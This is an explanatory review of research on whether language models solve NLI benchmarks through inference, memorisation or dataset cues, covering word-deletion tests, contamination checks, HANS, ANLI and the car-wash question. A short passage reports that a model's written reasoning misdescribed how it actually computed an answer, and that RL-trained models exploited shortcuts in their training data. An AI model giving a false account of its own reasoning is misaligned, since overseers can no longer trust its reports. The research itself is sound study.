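Damaging the test items, for example by deleting every noun, helps to tell these explanations apart. A model that relies on understanding should then do badly, because much of the information it needs is missing, so high accuracy is a warning sign. A model that has memorised the items might still recognise them, but this should help only with items that were in its training data. A model that relies on cues such as "not" should do well on both old and new items as long as the cues remain, and lose that advantage once they are deleted.

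### Deleting the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ran this kind of test on eight large language models and several smaller fine-tuned ones. They deleted whole classes of words, such as nouns, or shuffled the word order. Without nouns, the premise "The committee rejected the budget" becomes "The rejected the", and the hypothesis "The committee did not reject the budget" becomes "The did not reject the". In earlier work, people found many such items difficult or impossible to label.

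To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated how much of its lead over guessing each one kept:

R = 100 × (perturbed score − chance) / (clean score − chance).

A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MNLI items and 72.8% on items with the nouns removed. Chance is 33.3%, so R, the percentage of above-chance accuracy that remains, is 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or about 72.

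Accuracy alone can be misleading here, because damaged text often pushes a model towards a single answer. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by taking each answer's score on an item, subtracting that answer's average score over all items, and then picking the highest result. For example, if "neutral" averages −0.3 and "entailment" −2.0, and an item scores −0.6 and −1.0, the model would answer "neutral". After the subtraction, the scores are −0.3 and +1.0, so the answer becomes "entailment". The correction raised DeepSeek's R on MNLI from 22 to 49. It requires access to the answer scores, which Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 don't provide.

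The table gives accuracy on intact items and R after nouns or verbs are deleted. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds.

| Model | MNLI, intact | R without nouns | R without verbs | ANLI, intact | R without nouns | R without verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (a larger version for ANLI) | 87.8% | 72 | 81 | 56.1% | 24 | 66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 74 | 75.2% | 29 | 60 |
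| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 79 | 61.6% | 19 | 49 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 76 | 51.4% | 14 | 50 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 66 | 55.6% | 25 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71 | 71.4% | 26 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 64 | 57.7% | 25 | 58 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 50 | 63.6% | 23 | 47 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8% | 43 | 60 | 77.9% | 38 | 68 |

When nouns were removed, every model that answers directly kept 36% to 72% of its lead over guessing on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference. The two OLMo 3 models, which were trained on the same data, kept 68% and 70% on MNLI, even though the larger one was 10 points more accurate on intact ANLI items.

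The contrast between the datasets probably overstates the role of artifacts. ANLI items often depend on details such as names and numbers. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted only the number words, the four open models kept at least 96% on MNLI but no more than 71% on ANLI. When verbs were deleted, the results on the two datasets were much closer. A pair with words deleted can still contain real evidence, since "rejected" and "did not reject" suggest a contradiction whatever the nouns were.

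### Did the models remember the items?

As one of several checks for contamination, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to guess it. On the sentence-pair tasks, the model guessed correctly 43% to 70% of the time, but often by copying the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and words from ANLI were about as easy to guess as words from MNLI.

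They also measured how predictable each item's rarest words were to the models. For OLMo 3 32B, these words were most predictable in ANLI's first two rounds. Those rounds use passages from Wikipedia, so the model may have been trained on the passages but not on the test itself.

OLMo's developers publish its pretraining data, which allows a more direct check of whether the model has seen the tests. A search of that data for 13-word sequences matched 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round, but only 21% of those in MNLI. It matched 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses in either dataset. If memorization explained the results, models should have held up better on ANLI than on MNLI, but they held up worse.

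Items with a premise in OLMo's data were also no more robust to damage than other items. Across four models, four datasets and five kinds of damage, only seven of 80 comparisons showed a difference clearly larger than chance, and those differences went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four.

The search can't rule out memorisation, because it covered the training data for OLMo 2, the previous version, and would miss paraphrased copies. The training data of Qwen and Muse Glimmer isn't available, so OLMo's data is only indirect evidence of what those models were trained on.

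An earlier study, *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar result with models whose training data was known. The researchers pretrained two Llama-type models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and looked for overlap between the training text and five NLI datasets. They found that overlap barely inflated the scores and that the training data contained hardly any text from HANS.

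### New items with and without the cues

The strongest test used 368 items that none of the models could have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took most of the premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the test then wrote some hypotheses by following the instructions given to MNLI's crowdworkers, with examples from its training set, and others while avoiding well-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the results, and the final set includes only items where they agreed with the intended label. The set has 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 without the cues and 52 pairs from revised Wikipedia articles.

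The table shows R for the two styles, first without nouns and then with only nouns and verbs left. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes "not", "no" and "never".

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
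| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

When the nouns were removed, all eight models did better on the items in MNLI's style. The items were new, so memorization can't explain this. The advantage disappeared when the small words were removed, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

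That reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting "not" from "The committee did not reject the budget" turns a contradiction into an entailment, so even a perfect reader would get the damaged item wrong. The results without nouns are stronger evidence. In the MNLI-style set, the models lost 11 to 28 points less on items that a simple classifier could label from the hypothesis alone than on the others, and the difference was statistically clear for seven of the eight models.

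On MNLI, this difference appeared consistently only in Qwen3.8 and the two OLMo models. GPT-4o lost more on the items that the classifier could label. The new items may exaggerate the effect because they have stronger cues than the original dataset. The classifier got 65.5% of the MNLI-style items right, compared with 54.3% of MNLI. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, and most items had only one annotator.

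The models scored between 93% and 98% on intact cue-free items, so they did not need the cues to do well. They can apparently draw the inference when they have to, but also use the cues when these are available. An ordinary MNLI score can't show whether inference or cues produced it.

High retention does not always indicate an artifact, either. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested six models on yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that pairs each question with passages of evidence. Without the evidence, the five models also tested on MNLI kept 64% to 89% of their lead over guessing, probably because they had already learned the answers. Someone who wants correct answers may not mind that, but it makes the score a poor measure of reading comprehension.

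### Where could prompted models have learned MNLI's cues?

RoBERTa learned MNLI's artifacts from its training set. The eight large models received MNLI items only in prompts, yet their results look similar, possibly because their developers had trained them on such data. For example, OLMo 2 was trained on the Flan instruction collection, which includes a version of SNLI. The contamination checks were for test items, so they would not have revealed this. A model can learn a dataset's artifacts from its training items alone, as RoBERTa did. So even if the models used shortcuts rather than memory, they could still have trained on MNLI.

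Models may also learn the cues from general text. People often use negation to deny a claim, for example. LLaMA and PaLM used word frequency as a sign of entailment after pretraining alone. OLMo's public data would let researchers separate the effects of NLI examples from those of general text by comparing a model trained with the examples to one trained without them.

The examples in the prompt don't seem to be the source. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave the OLMo models five solved examples, either intact or without nouns. With either kind, R on MNLI was 67 for the smaller model and 72 for the larger. By contrast, RoBERTa's accuracy on pairs without nouns rose from 72.8% to 77.7% when it was fine-tuned on such pairs. This fits Brown and colleagues' view that a model learns little about a dataset's peculiarities from a short prompt.

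### HANS and the Shortcut Suite

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Shortcut Suite, which combines parts of HANS with altered MNLI items. One alteration adds an irrelevant negated statement, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis. Others add repetitive phrases to the premise or rewrite it in the style of the Bible. The table gives some of the results, and its HANS columns cover only non-entailed pairs, where the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer.

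| Model and prompt | Ordinary MNLI | HANS, rearranged words | HANS, copied stretch | HANS, copied clause | MNLI, negation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 85.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 81.3% | 100.0% | 61.3% | 94.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 56.7% | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 61.7% | 38.7% | 23.3% | 9.3% | 50.0% |
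| Llama 2 13B, no examples | 54.3% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 54.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 57.7% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, three examples | 57.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 45.2% |

GPT-4 had largely stopped using the overlap shortcut on rearranged words, but the added negation lowered its score by 31 points. Some of those errors are debatable, because a reader could reasonably call a hypothesis neutral if half of it is about colours that the premise never mentions.

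Yuan and colleagues concluded that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. Their Llama 2 results support this only when the prompt includes examples. Without examples, the 70-billion-parameter model did better than the 13-billion one on two of the three HANS columns and about the same on the third. With three examples, the largest Llama 2 answered "entailment" to nearly every HANS pair. It may have developed a general preference for that answer, which on HANS is indistinguishable from the overlap shortcut.

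Newer models still fail on HANS after fine-tuning on a little MNLI data. In 2026, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI items, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. Both models scored 92% to 93% on MNLI and at least 99% on entailed HANS pairs, but only 39.2% and 45.1% on non-entailed ones. At the rate Tu and colleagues counted, 1,000 items contain about two counterexamples to the overlap rule. An ordinarily trained BERT did much worse in *UNMASK* (2026), getting less than 10% of each kind of non-entailed pair right.

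Gao and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to make the right answer more probable after an instruction to use the full meaning, and less probable after an instruction to rely on word overlap. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose to 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen. Just adding the first instruction to the training prompts changed accuracy by no more than about three points. They did not report the models' scores before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the reliance on word overlap came from the 1,000 fine-tuning items.

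Prompted models have improved a great deal on ANLI. GPT-3 averaged 37% over the three rounds in 2020, and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 75.2% in 2026. In 2024, the best model that Madaan and colleagues tested scored below 70% on the third and hardest round. They also examined 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's errors on MNLI and found that all of them involved some ambiguity. A strong model's error rate on MNLI is therefore a poor measure of how often it reasons badly.

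### Does reasoning before answering help?

Grok 4.7 was the only model in the noun test that reasoned before it answered, and it kept nearly as much of its lead on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution because this is one model, tested on only 400 items per task and without the correction for a preferred answer. Chance could move its MNLI figure by a dozen points in either direction. Mistral Large 3, also tested without the correction, likewise shows a smaller contrast between the two tasks than most of the other models. Like the others, Grok did better on the new items with MNLI's cues than without them.

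In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) hid the question and showed 12 models only the possible answers. GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions that usually have four options. Reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and dataset when the question was hidden, and in 25 when it was shown.

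A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may not be relying on an artifact. Some of the models' written reasoning was superficial, as when one chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But more often they recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to guess the question. On ARC, the questions they guessed matched the original 83% of the time when they chose the right answer, and 9% of the time when they chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

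Their analysis depends on the written reasoning fairly describing how the model reached its answer. The reasoning passed several checks, such as mentioning cues that the researchers had planted, but written reasoning has been misleading in other cases. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum of two such numbers, but then said it had added the digits and carried the one.

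Training a model to reason doesn't protect it from flawed data either. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) tested this with questions about what characters in a story believe. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained to reason, using reinforcement learning, on a dataset they could solve with shortcuts. They scored well on that dataset but generalised poorly, and their written reasoning was worse than that of models without this training.

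### Are newer benchmarks free of artifacts?

New datasets prevent memorisation for a while, but they can have artifacts of their own. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a small model fine-tuned to pick from the answer options without seeing the questions scored 83% on a recent version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

On *SEA-NLI* (2026), an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian culture, models with 27 billion parameters had F1 scores of about 77 to 88 on full items and only 21 to 29 on hypotheses alone, below the 33 expected from guessing. This could mean that the dataset has fewer artifacts, but the models may just have favoured one answer when the premise was missing. A model that calls every hypothesis neutral would score only about 17 if F1 is averaged over three equally common labels. A classifier trained on the hypotheses would be a better test for artifacts.

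### The car wash problem

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The models were following the short distance, a cue that correctly favours walking in most other cases.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, pointed out that the answer "drive" doesn't prove a model has understood the problem, because the model might always choose the cautious option. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit reverses the right choice. For instance, a person collecting a couch needs a vehicle, but a person collecting a lamp can walk. Five people rated every scenario, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the raters clearly agreed.

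They measured selectivity, which is how often a model chooses the demanding option when it is necessary, minus how often it does so when it isn't. A model that always drives gets 0, just as a model that always applies the overlap rule does no better than chance on HANS as a whole.

| Model | Demanding option when needed | Demanding option when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
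| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models in the study chose the demanding option too often when it was unnecessary, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the raters. The raters' score is somewhat inflated, because the same ratings determined which scenarios stayed in the set. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first in the first column but fourth on selectivity.

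The hosted models still made the original error when Li and colleagues tested them in July 2026. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models correctly chose driving only 46% of the time on average. The viral question may have been in some models' training data, but memorising the answer "drive" would not help with the version in which walking is right.

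Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open models. Distance should not have mattered if the models had taken into account that the car must be present. Instead, their preference for walking fell as distance increased, in much the same way as when the destination was a coffee shop. The need for the car only shifted their preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance, but its preference followed the same curve, with a stronger overall leaning towards driving.

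Asking four of the models to think step by step changed their selectivity by at most about 0.01. Asking them to list the conditions for reaching the goal did not help reliably either, and made GPT-5.4 choose the demanding option more often when it wasn't needed. On an earlier set of 500 questions without such closely matched pairs, the same instruction had seemed to improve GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points.
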